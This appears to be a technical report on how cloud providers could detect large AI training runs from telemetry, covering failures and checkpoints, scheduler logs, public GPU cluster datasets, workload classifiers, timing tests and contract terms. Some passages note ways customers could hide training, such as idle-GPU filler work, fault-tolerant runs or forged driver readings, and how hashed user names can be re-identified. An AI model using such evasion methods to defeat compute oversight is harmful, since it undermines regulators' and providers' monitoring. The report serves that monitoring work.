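For 10,000 GPUs at Llama 3's failure rate, the average time between failures is about five hours. If training pauses for 5 minutes at each save, the formula gives an interval of 55 minutes between saves. With a 10-second pause, the interval falls to 10 minutes. The larger jobs on Meta's research clusters typically saved once an hour.

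Teams don't always choose the best interval, and they may change it during a project. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes engineers who began saving more often after losing a substantial amount of work to restarts. ByteRobust can save at every step with less than 0.9% overhead. It keeps the copies in the servers' ordinary memory and on local disks, with backups on other servers in the cluster, so there may be no bursts of writes to the provider's storage.

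With hourly checkpoints, each failure destroys about half an hour of training progress on average, which the run must then repeat. Performance counters and power meters count this work both times, so they overstate the compute that contributed to the finished model.

### Spare servers and partial restarts

Customers often rent more servers than their job uses. The K2 team kept four spare servers beside the 60 in use, so a bill for 64 would have overstated the job's size by about 7%. When a server failed, the team replaced it with a spare. If the customer has already paid for the spare, the bill doesn't change, so the provider has to infer the replacement from activity stopping on one server and starting on another.

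The number of servers replaced can also differ from the number that broke. ByteRobust sometimes removes every server in a suspect group because finding the faulty one would take longer. In one case it replaced the six servers that held successive layers of a model, and days of testing then showed that two had defective GPUs. A provider that saw six servers leave together might overcount the faults. It might also learn that the model's layers were spread over six servers, which the customer hadn't disclosed.

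Many restarts don't involve replacing a machine. *MoFa* (2025) describes some faults that a job can recover from by restarting the affected processes on the same machines. ByteRobust handles many code changes in a similar way. The provider would see work pause and resume, but no failed server. A crash in the customer's program looks much the same, unless the customer reports it or an agent collects the error message.

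Such crashes are common on new hardware, for which the software may not be ready. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes problems on a cluster of 60 servers with NVIDIA B200 GPUs, where a programming tool did not yet support the necessary version of CUDA. Customers have little reason to report these problems to a provider that can't fix them.

Fault-tolerant training could remove the signal from simultaneous stops altogether. GPUs in the same run stop together because each has to wait for the others. If the healthy copies of a model continued while a broken one recovered, only the GPUs holding the broken copy would stop, and a single run on 10,000 GPUs could look like many small ones. Kokolis and colleagues note renewed interest in training methods that relax this need to wait. A customer could also hide a halt by running meaningless calculations on the idle GPUs, though this would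 use extra electricity and complicate the restart.

### Why failure rates change

Failure rates vary for reasons other than workload, so a month's failure count doesn't show whether a cluster was idle or running a larger job. On Meta's larger research cluster, the rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days within a year. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023, and a few servers with bad network links pushed the rate up in the summer of 2024. Some increases came from better monitoring. After adding a health check, Meta began counting faults that had probably been there all along.

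New clusters are also more likely to contain faulty GPUs, according to *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which covers a family of models trained on a brand-new cluster. The team had to submit a new job by hand after each error. Once the cluster opened to other users, the job also had to wait for enough free servers, so a long gap before a restart could reflect a busy queue rather than a difficult repair.

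Newer chips can be more reliable in some ways and less reliable in others. On Delta, the H100s had almost none of the GSP and NVLink faults that affected the A100s, but uncorrectable memory errors occurred 3.2 times as often per GPU. Cui and colleagues attribute this mainly to the H100's larger memory. The H100s had also been in service for only 146 days, against 895 for the A100s, so part of the difference may come from their age.

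## Scheduler records and public cluster datasets

A scheduler is the software that decides which jobs run on a shared cluster, when they start and which servers they use. Its records show directly which GPUs were running the same job. A provider can also infer this when one broken server stops 10,000 GPUs.

A user submits a job with a request, such as 512 GPUs for up to two days. The scheduler queues the job, starts it when enough GPUs are free, and records how it ended. Distributed training usually needs all its GPUs at once, so the scheduler keeps the job waiting until all of them are free.

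### What Slurm and Kubernetes record

Slurm, which many research clusters use, can keep an accounting record of every job. Kubernetes schedules pods, each containing one or more packaged programs that run together on a single server. A training job on 64 servers typically consists of 64 pods.

| | Slurm | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | User and account | Namespace (a named section of the cluster); the user may appear only in a separate audit log |
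| Name | Job name and working directory | Pod name, labels and software image |
| Request | GPUs, processors, memory and time limit | GPUs, processors and memory |
| Timing | Submission, start and end | Creation of the pod, start and end of each program |
| Placement | List of servers | The server for each pod |
| Result | Final status and exit code | Final status, and an exit code for each program |

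The queue time is the gap between submission and start. The exit code is a number that a program returns when it stops, normally 0 for success.

Operators can build much the same job log from Slurm or Kubernetes. Shanghai AI Laboratory ran Slurm on its Seren cluster and Kubernetes on its Kalos cluster. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* reports that the laboratory's job log includes submission, start and end times, final status, requested resources and working directory. Kubernetes keeps less history on its own than Slurm, because a pod's record disappears when someone deletes the pod. An operator who wants a permanent log has to copy the records elsewhere.

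Like billing tags, the job name and working directory can give away a job's purpose, but the user chooses both.

A scheduler doesn't need information about what a program does. Weng, Xiao and colleagues (2022) explain in *MLaaS in the Wild* that the scheduler for PAI, Alibaba's machine-learning platform, has information only about containers and can't distinguish training from inference. They labeled some workloads by hand. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* that Alibaba's records for a newer cluster, Alibaba Serverless Infrastructure (ASI), include the job type and model type that users provide. They could also show that, in one month of inference with Alibaba's Qwen models, models of up to 30 billion parameters used 60.9% of the GPU-hours.

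### Who runs the scheduler

Users of a managed platform such as PAI submit their jobs to the provider, so the provider has a record of each one. With managed Kubernetes, the provider runs the control software and the database that holds the pod records. CoreWeave's monitoring system evidently receives Slurm and Kubernetes records too, since customers can overlay hardware readings on them.

A customer who rents whole servers can install its own scheduler. For the earlier bill of 1,250 servers over 30 days, the customer's Slurm database might list twenty training runs and thousands of short tests, while the provider records one long allocation. Large AI developers have good reason to choose this arrangement because it lets them decide which of their teams gets GPUs first.

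Scheduler records similarly lack detail about interactive work, even when the operator runs the scheduler. Li and colleagues found that development tasks ran longest because developers keep their coding sessions open. The scheduler records each session as one job, although the developer may have run dozens of programs in it.

### The public datasets

Several operators have published scheduler records, mostly so that researchers can test new scheduling methods. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) describes the first widely used dataset, from a Microsoft service called Philly. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) added records from four clusters in Helios, a data centre of the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Records from Acme,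 the data centre that contains Seren and Kalos, followed in 2024.

| Dataset | Period | GPUs | Jobs | Main fields | Sampling of hardware readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly (Microsoft) | October–December 2017 | 2,490 | 96,260 | Arrival time, GPUs requested, placement, outcome | 1 minute |
| Helios (SenseTime) | April–September 2020 | 6,416 | 3.36 million | Slurm job records, daily quota of each group | None |
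| PAI (Alibaba) | July–August 2020 | 6,742 | 1.26 million | Arrival and completion times, resources requested and used | 15 seconds |
| Acme (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | March–August 2023 | 4,704 | 1.09 million | Times, status, resources requested, working directory | 15 seconds |
| ASI (Alibaba) | Six months of 2025 | 155,410 | 14 million | Resources requested, scheduling delay, job type, model type, priority | 20 seconds |

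Many datasets are smaller or more specialised. Alibaba released records from more than 6,200 GPUs in 2023. A separate Alibaba release covers two weeks of training jobs on over 800 servers, to help researchers study how jobs compete for the network. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026) contains a year of Slurm records from a French physics institute. The MIT Supercloud dataset (2022) comes from a university cluster, and researchers have used its labelled jobs to train workload classifiers.

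Operators can collect hardware readings more often than the table suggests. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes an academic cluster that recorded readings from 756 GPUs every second for 31 days and linked them to individual jobs. That is about two billion samples of each quantity, and the study calls this rate practical at that scale.

Almost all these records concern an organisation's own staff or researchers. Philly and Helios served teams inside their companies, Acme is a private data centre, and ASI serves 81 departments of Alibaba. PAI is closer to a public cloud, because Alibaba also sells the platform to outside companies, but the 1,300 users in the dataset may all have been Alibaba's own. *SDLog* (2025) mentions traces from Microsoft's public cloud, Azure. The 2017 release covers 2 million virtual machines and the 2019 release covers 2.6 million. Both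 track the virtual machines and their resource use, but not the jobs running inside them.

The datasets therefore show what an operator can record when it controls the scheduler and its users work for the same organisation. They are weak evidence of what a cloud company records about outside customers.

### A few jobs use most of the GPU time

In the Philly, Helios, PAI and Acme datasets, most jobs ran on a single GPU and fewer than 7% requested more than eight. Single-GPU jobs used more than 68% of GPU time in PAI but less than 2% in Acme. On Kalos, one of Acme's clusters, jobs with at least 256 GPUs used more than 96% of GPU time.

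The Shanghai researchers also sorted Acme's jobs by purpose, relying on the division that submitted each job and on details such as its name. On Kalos, the split was extremely uneven:

| Work | Share of GPU jobs | Share of GPU time | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.2% | 94.0% | Often more than 100 GPUs |
| Evaluation | 92.9% | 0.8% | Usually fewer than 4 GPUs |
| Other, including debugging | 3.9% | 5.2% | Varied |

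Pretraining is the main training run, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Evaluation means testing a model on standard tasks, and the laboratory regularly evaluated checkpoints of models still in training. On Seren, which also ran fine-tuning, pretraining made up 0.9% of jobs but 69.5% of GPU time.

An analyst could have found most of the pretraining on Kalos from job size alone, by treating every job with at least 256 GPUs as pretraining. Those jobs used more than 96% of the GPU time and pretraining used 94.0%, so pretraining jobs of that size must have used at least 90%. The analyst would also have mislabeled at least 2% of the GPU time as pretraining.

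It would do worse on clusters that, unlike Acme's, also serve users, because inference jobs can be large too. Online inference accounts for 54.6% of ASI's workload and training for 19.5%. Even ASI leaves out the runs of most interest to regulators, because Li and colleagues excluded the pretraining of the largest foundation models, which usually happens on dedicated clusters. The largest generative-AI job in the trace used over 2,000 GPUs and more than 800,000 GPU-hours. At an H100's peak 16-bit speed, 800,000 GPU-hours allow about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, well below the European threshold of 10^25.

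### Utilization and daily patterns

Average GPU utilization varies widely between clusters. The mean was 52% in Philly, while the median was 4% in PAI, 97% on Acme's Seren cluster and 99% on its Kalos cluster. But Acme's median SM activity was only about 40%, so even GPUs that appeared fully used left much of their capacity idle.

Job placement explains some of the low utilization readings. Jeon and colleagues found that jobs on 16 GPUs averaged 43.7% utilization when the scheduler placed them on two servers, and 28.6% when it spread them over eight. Spreading a job over more servers slows communication and increases interference from other jobs. An analyst who saw only the lower figure might wrongly conclude that the customer had a lighter workload.

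In ASI's records, requests for training GPUs also rose during the day, presumably because engineers submit jobs then, so demand that rises every morning does not necessarily indicate a service for users. SM utilization was a better guide. It followed a daily cycle for online inference, with a median of only 6%, but not for training, because long jobs kept running through the night.

A scheduler can also allocate GPUs to programs that never start properly. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, examined 40 million execution records from ASI and found that 52.7% never reached the "ready" state, although the servers had enough GPUs. They treat this as wasted capacity, but the "ready" flag doesn't measure computation. The percentage also counts records, so the share of wasted GPU-hours could be quite different. The finding is still another reason to treat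 GPU-hours only as an upper limit.

### Failed and repeated jobs

In Philly, 17.2% of jobs ended unsuccessfully and users stopped another 13.5%. Together these jobs used about 55% of the GPU time. In Acme, around 40% of jobs failed. Infrastructure faults caused only 11% of the failures that the Shanghai researchers classified, but these failures accounted for more than 82% of the GPU time of failed jobs because they tended to affect large pretraining jobs.

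Comparisons between datasets can be wrong because of confusion over definitions. Hu and colleagues report that failed jobs used over a third of Philly's GPU time, compared with 9.3% in Helios. Jeon and colleagues' own table for Philly attributes 17.8% of GPU time to unsuccessful jobs and 37.7% to jobs that users stopped, so Hu and colleagues may have confused the two categories.

Philly also retried failed jobs automatically and kept all of a job's attempts in a single record. Its longest job is recorded as taking 60 days, which covers three attempts, including a successful one of about 25 days. If each attempt counted as a separate job, the average duration would fall from 7.9 hours to 4.8. Reported durations for ASI also use different units, with Li and colleagues giving a median running time of five hours per job and Zhang and Liao giving a median of 25 minutes per execution record.

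Weng and colleagues found that 65% of PAI's tasks ran at least five times in two months, and they could predict the duration of most recurring tasks to within 25%. A task that runs every night for the same length of time is more likely to be routine production work, such as updating a recommendation model, than development of a new large model.

Users also tend to hit the same failure repeatedly. For Philly's eight most common causes of failure, affected users averaged 38.8 failures each from the same cause. In the most extreme case, 65 users had 12,076 crashes from running out of CPU memory. A series of short, failed jobs from one user probably means the user is debugging.

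### Reading one job record

The following record is invented, but it has the fields that a Slurm dataset could contain after the publisher has removed names:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| User | 7f3a91 |
| Job name | Removed |
| Request | 64 servers with eight H100s each |
| Submitted | 3 March, 09:12:05 |
| Started | 3 March, 09:12:41 |
| Ended | 4 March, 06:48:41 |
| Result | Failed, exit code 1 |
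| Placement | 64 neighbouring servers |

The user asked for 512 GPUs together and held them for 21.6 hours, or about 11,000 GPU-hours. At the H100's 16-bit peak, the job could have performed at most 3.9 × 10^22 operations, less than half the lowest European threshold.

Other fields give weaker hints. A wait of 36 seconds for 512 GPUs suggests reserved capacity or a quiet cluster. In Acme, most GPUs were reserved for pretraining, while the small evaluation jobs waited longest. Placement on neighbouring servers suggests that the GPUs needed to communicate heavily. Li and colleagues measured 27% more bandwidth for AllReduce operations when the GPUs shared one access switch, and many users with large models request this placement. The exit code shows that the program reported an error, which could have come from a bug or a broken GPU.

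A scheduler record doesn't show whether the job was training a model or simulating the weather, and it contains nothing about a model's design or data. Like a bill, it doesn't show whether the GPUs were busy. The GPUs may not have worked on the same program, because a user can run 64 separate experiments inside one allocation.

An analyst can answer some of these questions from neighbouring records. If user 7f3a91 submitted an identical request at 06:53, the second job was probably a restart of the first. Identifying restarts matters for compute accounting because a long training run rarely fits in one record. Fewer than 5% of Acme's jobs lasted more than a day, which the Shanghai researchers attribute to frequent failures. A two-month run could therefore leave dozens of records, each far below any threshold, and the analyst would have to add them up.

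Small jobs from the same user could also help identify what a large job is doing. Acme's evaluation jobs typically arrived in batches, many at the same moment. If a batch of one-GPU jobs arrived every few hours during a 512-GPU job, the user was very likely training a model and testing its checkpoints. A physics simulation would be less likely to produce that pattern.

### What publishers remove

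Publishers usually hide the fields that name people and projects. Alibaba obscured user and job names in the PAI dataset, according to *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* (2025). In the ASI dataset, Li and colleagues replaced the names of non-NVIDIA chips with labels such as XPU-A and reduced job priorities to high and low.

Publishers often hash users' names, which turns each name into a string of characters. The same name always gives the same string, so readers can group one person's jobs without learning who the person is. But if the publisher doesn't mix a secret value into the calculation, anyone with a staff list can hash every name on it and look for matches.

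Researchers need a way to link related jobs to study repeated ones. *ATLAS*, a dataset derived from PAI, keeps user tags alongside the resources requested and the actual running times. The French physics dataset lets researchers group jobs by user, account or section of the cluster.

No one seems to have published an attempt to re-identify users in these GPU datasets, so the risk has to be judged from the fields they contain. Philly's users submitted 96,260 jobs in 75 days, slightly under one a minute. Someone who knew that a colleague had started a 16-GPU job at about half past two on a certain day could probably find it, then use the hashed user name to find all the colleague's other jobs. Unusual users and jobs are even easier to recognise. In PAI, the top 5% of users ran about 77% of all task instances. In Helios, the average GPU job used 3.7 GPUs and the largest used 2,048.

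Publishing fewer fields lowers the risk that someone could identify a user. *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads* (2025) reports that researchers can't match some simplified copies of public traces to the originals. Those copies have no job identifiers and keep little beyond timestamps, durations and GPU counts. The paper raises this as a criticism of the copies' usefulness and doesn't test whether a determined person could identify a user from them. The University of Chicago's *Open Data* site avoids the problem by publishing daily and monthly totals for its GPU cluster.

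Missing fields also limit what an outsider can learn about the workload. Zhang and Liao found that the job identifier is blank in 89% of the labelled ASI records, and that the table of job executions doesn't show when each one ran. An outsider therefore can't reliably reconstruct a long training run from its restarts. The table may also be incomplete. Its jobs add up to 43% of the cluster's available GPU-hours, while Li and colleagues report that 93% of the GPUs were allocated to users. The two teams may have counted differently.

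A provider that runs the scheduler does not have these gaps, because its own copy of each record still includes the account and job name.

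## How well combined telemetry identifies training

A scheduler record can show that 512 GPUs worked on one job, but not whether the job was training a model. A provider can try to tell by feeding several kinds of readings into a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. In the most thorough published test, a classifier that used nine routine readings was right about 98% of the time. On a cloud where few jobs are training, most of the jobs it flagged as training would still be false alarms.

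### Building a classifier

Researchers start with runs already labelled as training, inference or something else. They often run the programs themselves, because real records rarely contain these labels. In *OmniPilot* (2026), a team searched the scheduler records of 500,000 jobs on a shared cluster and could identify only 903 that resembled vLLM, the inference server. The team chose not to read users' job scripts because doing so would have invaded their privacy.

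The researchers then split each run's readings into windows of equal length, often 30 seconds, and reduce each window to a list of numbers called features. Some features are averages, and others, such as autocorrelation, measure rhythm. Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series of readings and the same series shifted by a few seconds, and it is close to 1 when the pattern repeats at that interval.

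Suppose one GPU is training a model and draws 650 watts for four seconds and 150 watts for one, over and over. Another generates tokens at a steady 550 watts. With one reading a second, their features would be:

| Feature of the power readings | Training | Token generation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 550 watts | 550 watts |
| Standard deviation | 200 watts | Close to 0 |
| Autocorrelation at 1 second | About −0.25 | No clear pattern |
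| Autocorrelation at 5 seconds | Close to 1 | No clear pattern |

The mean doesn't distinguish these two GPUs, but the spread and the five-second cycle easily do. Sampling once a second captures only patterns that take at least two seconds to repeat, so the cycle of faster training steps would be lost.

A learning algorithm then searches the labelled windows for combinations of features that go with each label. A common choice is a random forest, which builds hundreds of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a window's features, and the forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the window shows training.

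The researchers test the classifier on runs it wasn't trained on. They have to keep all the windows from one run together, in either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring windows are nearly identical and splitting them between the two sets would inflate the measured accuracy.

### The early result on university data

For several years the standard result came from Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*. They used 3,430 hand-labelled deep-learning jobs from the MIT Supercloud dataset, with seven readings for each GPU, including utilization, memory, temperature and power. They divided each job's whole record into 100 or 1,000 windows and took the mean or standard deviation of the readings in each window. Their best classifiers were more than 95% accurate, while an older method using one continuous stretch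 of readings from each job reached 90% at best.

The classifiers had to decide which of ten neural networks a job was running. The labelled data, described in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), contains only neural networks, so the 95% figure doesn't show that a provider could tell training from inference, or either one from a physics simulation.

The figure is probably also too high for new jobs. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 GPU records. Weiss and colleagues split the data by GPU record and don't mention keeping each job's records together. The training data could therefore have included readings from one GPU while the test data included readings from another GPU working on the same job at the same time.

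Heim and colleagues cited the result in 2024 as evidence that providers could classify workloads, but they had three reservations about using such methods in production. Researchers had mostly run the labelled workloads themselves, with more uniform software and datasets than real customers would use. They had tested only a few hardware configurations and scales. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

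### A test on nine GPU models

Rahman and Tajdari addressed some of these problems in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, published in June 2026. They asked only whether a GPU was training a model. Once a second, they read nine values through NVML: GPU utilization, memory utilization, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over PCIe.

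They collected 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA models, from a laptop GPU to the A100, H100, H200 and B200:

| Work | Runs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 | Image recognition, language models of up to 70 billion parameters, fine-tuning |
| Disguised training | 421 | Training altered to look like other work |
| Inference | 352 | Language models, image classification, speech recognition |
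| Other | 185 | Scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering, idle GPUs |

From each window they computed 166 features. Most were basic statistics, 13 for each of the nine readings. The rest included autocorrelation at intervals from 1 to 20 seconds, the ratio of power to utilization, and how quickly memory use levelled off. A random forest of 400 trees gave the best results. With 30-second windows from runs it had not seen, it scored as follows:

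| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all windows it classified correctly | 98.2% |
| Recall | Share of training windows it flagged as training | 98.9% |
| False-positive rate | Share of other windows it flagged as training | 3.06% |
| Precision | Share of flagged windows that were training | 97.4% |

Shorter windows worked almost as well, with 98.15% accuracy at five seconds. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up the evidence from each feature separately, reached only 89.8%. The classifier evidently depends on combinations of readings, such as variation in power together with a rise in memory use.

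Rahman and Tajdari present 98.2% accuracy as a baseline for ordinary work, but that figure covers 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must include disguised training similar to examples the classifier had learned from. Accuracy falls, sometimes sharply, when customers disguise their work in ways new to the classifier.

To measure accuracy on unfamiliar hardware, Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. On undisguised work it was 100% accurate for eight of the nine and 99.8% accurate for the B200 (their text gives 99.4%). Accuracy fell when the training data was less varied. Classifiers trained on a single data-centre model were still more than 90% accurate on other data-centre models, but those trained on one consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre hardware.

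A provider could therefore probably use such a classifier on a new NVIDIA chip without building another from scratch. New software is a harder test, because many of the programs in the new-chip test had also run on the other eight GPU models. When Rahman and Tajdari left out one ordinary workload at a time, the classifier averaged 97.6% accuracy on the missing workload.

They also checked whether a provider could identify training without timing data. On an H100, they measured arithmetic intensity (operations per byte of memory traffic) for 286 configurations that weren't training. 101 of them (35%) fell within the range measured for training, so a provider that used arithmetic intensity alone would flag them all. Prompt processing was among the closest matches, as it is in the hardware counters.

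### False alarms when training is rare

Suppose a provider applies the classifier once to each of 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs. At the published rates, it would flag 99 of the training runs. It would also flag 3.06% of the other 9,900 jobs, or about 303. Only 99 of the 402 flagged jobs, about a quarter, would be training runs.

This seems to contradict the precision of 97.4%, but precision depends on how common training is. The published rates imply that just over half of the windows in Rahman and Tajdari's test came from training. With the same recall and false-positive rate, the results for 10,000 jobs would be:

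| Share of jobs that are training | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 5,341 | 141 | 97% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

Accuracy is an even less useful measure than precision when training is rare. With 100 training runs among 10,000 jobs, the classifier would classify about 97% of them correctly, while a rule that never flagged a job as training would classify 99% correctly.

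The provider can reduce false alarms by acting only when the classifier is very confident, but it would then miss some training. Rahman and Tajdari expect providers to choose a high threshold to avoid bothering legitimate customers, and a regulator looking for secret training to choose a low one and accept more false alarms. If training runs made up 1% of workloads, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1% before even half the alarms were correct.

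### From windows to whole jobs

The example treats each job as a single window, but the published rates apply to 30-second windows, and a job may last for weeks. A GPU produces 2,880 such windows a day. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, about 88 of them would be flagged on an average GPU not used for training. If the provider raised an alarm after one flagged window, it would suspect most of its customers.

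A better rule requires several flagged windows close together, for instance three out of five. How much this helps depends on whether the mistakes are spread randomly or concentrated in the same jobs:

| Rule and pattern of mistakes | False alarms among 9,900 other jobs |
|---|---|
| One window for each job | 303 |
| Three of five windows, with mistakes falling at random | About 3 |
| Three of five windows, with the same 3.06% of jobs always resembling training | 303 |

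The true number is probably between 3 and 303. A company's large-batch document processing may resemble training all day, and watching it for longer won't correct the mistake. Kimpson used the three-in-five rule with a classifier of supply-current readings that wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of token-generation windows. The combination still raised three false alarms in 28 minutes. The windows overlapped, so one odd moment could affect several in a row.

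Alarms per hour or per job would be more useful to a provider than the share of windows, but Rahman and Tajdari's runs were too short to establish these rates for jobs that last days or weeks.

To judge a whole job, the provider also has to know which GPUs the job uses. When the customer runs the scheduler, network records can help. *LLMPrism* (2025) describes a production platform whose engineers know which machines each customer rents but not how the customer divides them among jobs. The paper's method uses about a minute of network traffic to group GPUs that exchange data. It then uses the provider's map of the cluster to join GPUs in the same server, because traffic between them never reaches a network switch.

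Combining telemetry from a job's GPUs makes the evidence more consistent, but the evidence doesn't grow in proportion to the number of GPUs. In a synchronous job, 512 GPUs do nearly the same thing at the same time, so a classifier that mislabels one is likely to mislabel the rest.

Filtering by job size is a better way to reduce false alarms. Heim and colleagues suggest looking only at workloads large enough to matter for regulation, which excludes the vast majority. Suppose only 50 of the 10,000 jobs use more than 1,000 GPUs, and 30 of those are training. The classifier would flag essentially all 30 and, on average, fewer than one of the other 20. This assumes that the published error rates hold for large jobs, which nobody has shown.

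### How far the tests are from a production cloud

Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 runs took about 65 hours in total, so the average run lasted less than three minutes. Each used at most eight GPUs on a single server. Meta's Llama 3 run used 16,384 GPUs and stopped 466 times in one 54-day period. Tests of a few minutes can't reproduce the checkpoints, failures and restarts of such a run. Rahman and Tajdari expect large training jobs to remain distinctive because their GPUs communicate so much. That is plausible, but the nine readings don't include network traffic between servers.

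The researchers acknowledge that their tests also left out inference servers with many simultaneous users, data processing and predictive analytics, all common uses of a cloud. A busy inference server that mixes prompt processing with token generation can look much like training in one-minute averages. The false-positive rate on real customers could therefore be well above 3.06%, or below it if most of them run steady, easily recognised services.

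Missing labels and restricted access are bigger obstacles than the amount of data. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) covers 75,703 jobs that ran in one month on Perlmutter, an American government supercomputer, with hardware counters matched to each job. But the labels show only whether computation or memory limited each job, not whether it was training or inference, and the data isn't public. Nobody has published a test on a similar number of real cloud jobs with reliable labels showing which ones were training.

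Many providers also lack the necessary readings. Of the nine that the classifier uses, Google's published out-of-band metrics include only power and temperature in the same form, and Google samples them once a minute. A 30-second window would therefore contain at most one reading of each, which is too few to show a rhythm. Rahman and Tajdari describe their result as a lower bound because a provider could add tensor-core counters, NVLink traffic or rack power. Those additions would probably help a provider that already collects all nine readings every second, but the lower bound doesn't apply to a provider with fewer or less frequent readings.

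The readings also have to be genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer doesn't control the host's operating system or hypervisor. For large AI jobs, this doesn't guarantee genuine readings, because the customer's own driver usually supplies the NVML values. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the software could report values it never measured, and that improving the classifier wouldn't fix this. An external current probe like theirs would avoid the problem.

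When customers or operators control the software, Rahman and Tajdari call for protected hardware that reads the counters, signs the results and checks that nobody has altered the monitoring program. Their accuracy figures depend on this protection, which ordinary NVML monitoring doesn't provide.

### Timing tests for an untrusted host

Monfared and colleagues (February 2026) start from the opposite assumption, that the host and even the GPU's firmware may be dishonest. Instead of trusting reported utilization, a checker sends the GPU a problem and times the answer. If other work is using the same part of the chip, the answer takes longer. They tried four kinds of problem:

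| Problem | Part of the GPU it tests |
|---|---|
| Searching for an input that gives a particular kind of hash | Ordinary processing units and memory |
| Calculations whose steps must run in order | Ordinary processing units |
| Multiplying very large matrices | Tensor cores |
| Hashing a large block of data stored on the GPU | HBM |

Language models ran on the same GPUs during the tests. On an H100, the matrix problems took longer when larger models were running. On an older T4, the hash search slowed down more with a model that occupied 9 GB than with one that occupied 2 GB.

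The memory test produced the clearest difference. The checker fills 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data and later asks for a calculation that needs all of it. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's ordinary memory. With a 72-billion-parameter model also on the GPU, there wasn't room for both, so some of the test data moved off the GPU, and the checker could detect this from the delay. The checker asks at random times, up to two minutes apart, so the customer can't prepare.

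These tests could help confirm that a GPU is idle when the customer says it is. They don't identify training, because Monfared and colleagues ran only inference alongside them, and a physics simulation could also slow the answers. The researchers set no formal thresholds and didn't measure how often the tests would be wrong.

The tests also use resources that customers pay for. The memory test barely affected the speed or power draw of a model that fitted in memory beside it, but it takes up three-quarters of the memory on a standard 80 GB H100. The other three tests run continuously and noticeably slowed the language models. A provider might use such tests for an occasional inspection that the customer has agreed to, but they would be hard to justify as routine monitoring across a whole cloud.

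### Checking a customer's declaration

Heim and colleagues don't propose that a classifier should decide by itself whether a customer has broken a rule. In their process, it checks what the customer has already declared:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could efficiently train one of the most advanced models. The list may be short.
2. It runs or simulates known workloads on each configuration and records labelled readings. Providers with similar hardware can pool their data.
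3. It sets thresholds or trains a classifier, and tests the result on those readings.
4. When a customer asks for one of the listed configurations, the provider verifies the customer's identity and asks what the machines are for.
5. The classifier compares the readings with the declaration, and the provider investigates further where useful, especially when the classifier isn't confident.

Suppose the customer with 1,250 servers declares that it uses them to run a chatbot, but the classifier labels most windows over two days as training. An engineer could check whether all 10,000 GPUs stop together when one server breaks, and whether traffic between servers follows the pattern of a gradient sum. The provider could then ask the customer for an explanation. If the customer has been processing a large archive of documents overnight, it can correct the declaration without anyone inspecting its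 files.

When customers declare their training runs, reviewers don't have to investigate alarms on those runs, but a larger share of the remaining alarms can be false. If customers declared 95 of the 100 training runs in the 10,000-job example, the classifier would flag the five undeclared runs and raise the same 303 false alarms, so only about one in 60 of the remaining alarms would identify an undeclared run. If two of the 50 largest jobs were undeclared training runs, the classifier would flag both and raise fewer than one false alarm on average. The process is therefore workable only if the provider filters jobs by size before checking declarations.

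Kimpson's monitor is stricter because it checks for any difference from recordings of the customer's declared work. Kimpson recommends supervising those recordings, spreading them over several days, and regularly testing that the monitor still responds to a known training run. The customer would have to declare and record every kind of work in advance. That may be reasonable for a company that serves a few models on a large cluster, but not for one that rents GPUs for whatever its engineers want to try next.

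Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which prompts an inquiry but doesn't by itself prove a violation. The customer may have made a mistake or had a good reason to change its plans. A provider that adopts this approach needs people who can investigate, a way for customers to respond, and permission to use the readings for this purpose.

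## What cloud contracts say about telemetry

A provider that wants to use telemetry to classify its customers' workloads needs to know whether its contracts allow this. In their standard contracts, AWS and Google Cloud restrict what they may do with customer content but set few limits on readings taken from the machines. How well a contract protects a reading therefore depends largely on whether the reading counts as content.

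### How AWS and Google divide the data

The AWS Customer Agreement of 1 June (AWS, 2026) uses "Your Content" for software, data, text, audio, video and images that a customer transfers to AWS for processing, storage or hosting. The term also covers "any computational results" that the customer derives from them, which would include the weights of a newly trained model. Google Cloud's Terms of Service use "Customer Data" for data that customers provide through its services and data they derive from that data.

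A power reading doesn't fit either definition well, because the customer neither hands it over nor derives it. The provider measures it.

| Kind of data | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Code, training data, weights | "Your Content" | "Customer Data" |
| Names, email addresses, billing contacts | "Account Information" | "Service Data" |
| Records of how a customer uses the service | "Individualized Usage Data", if AWS identifies them with the customer's account | "Service Data", if they are personal information |
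| Tags and names of machines | Not content | Not content |

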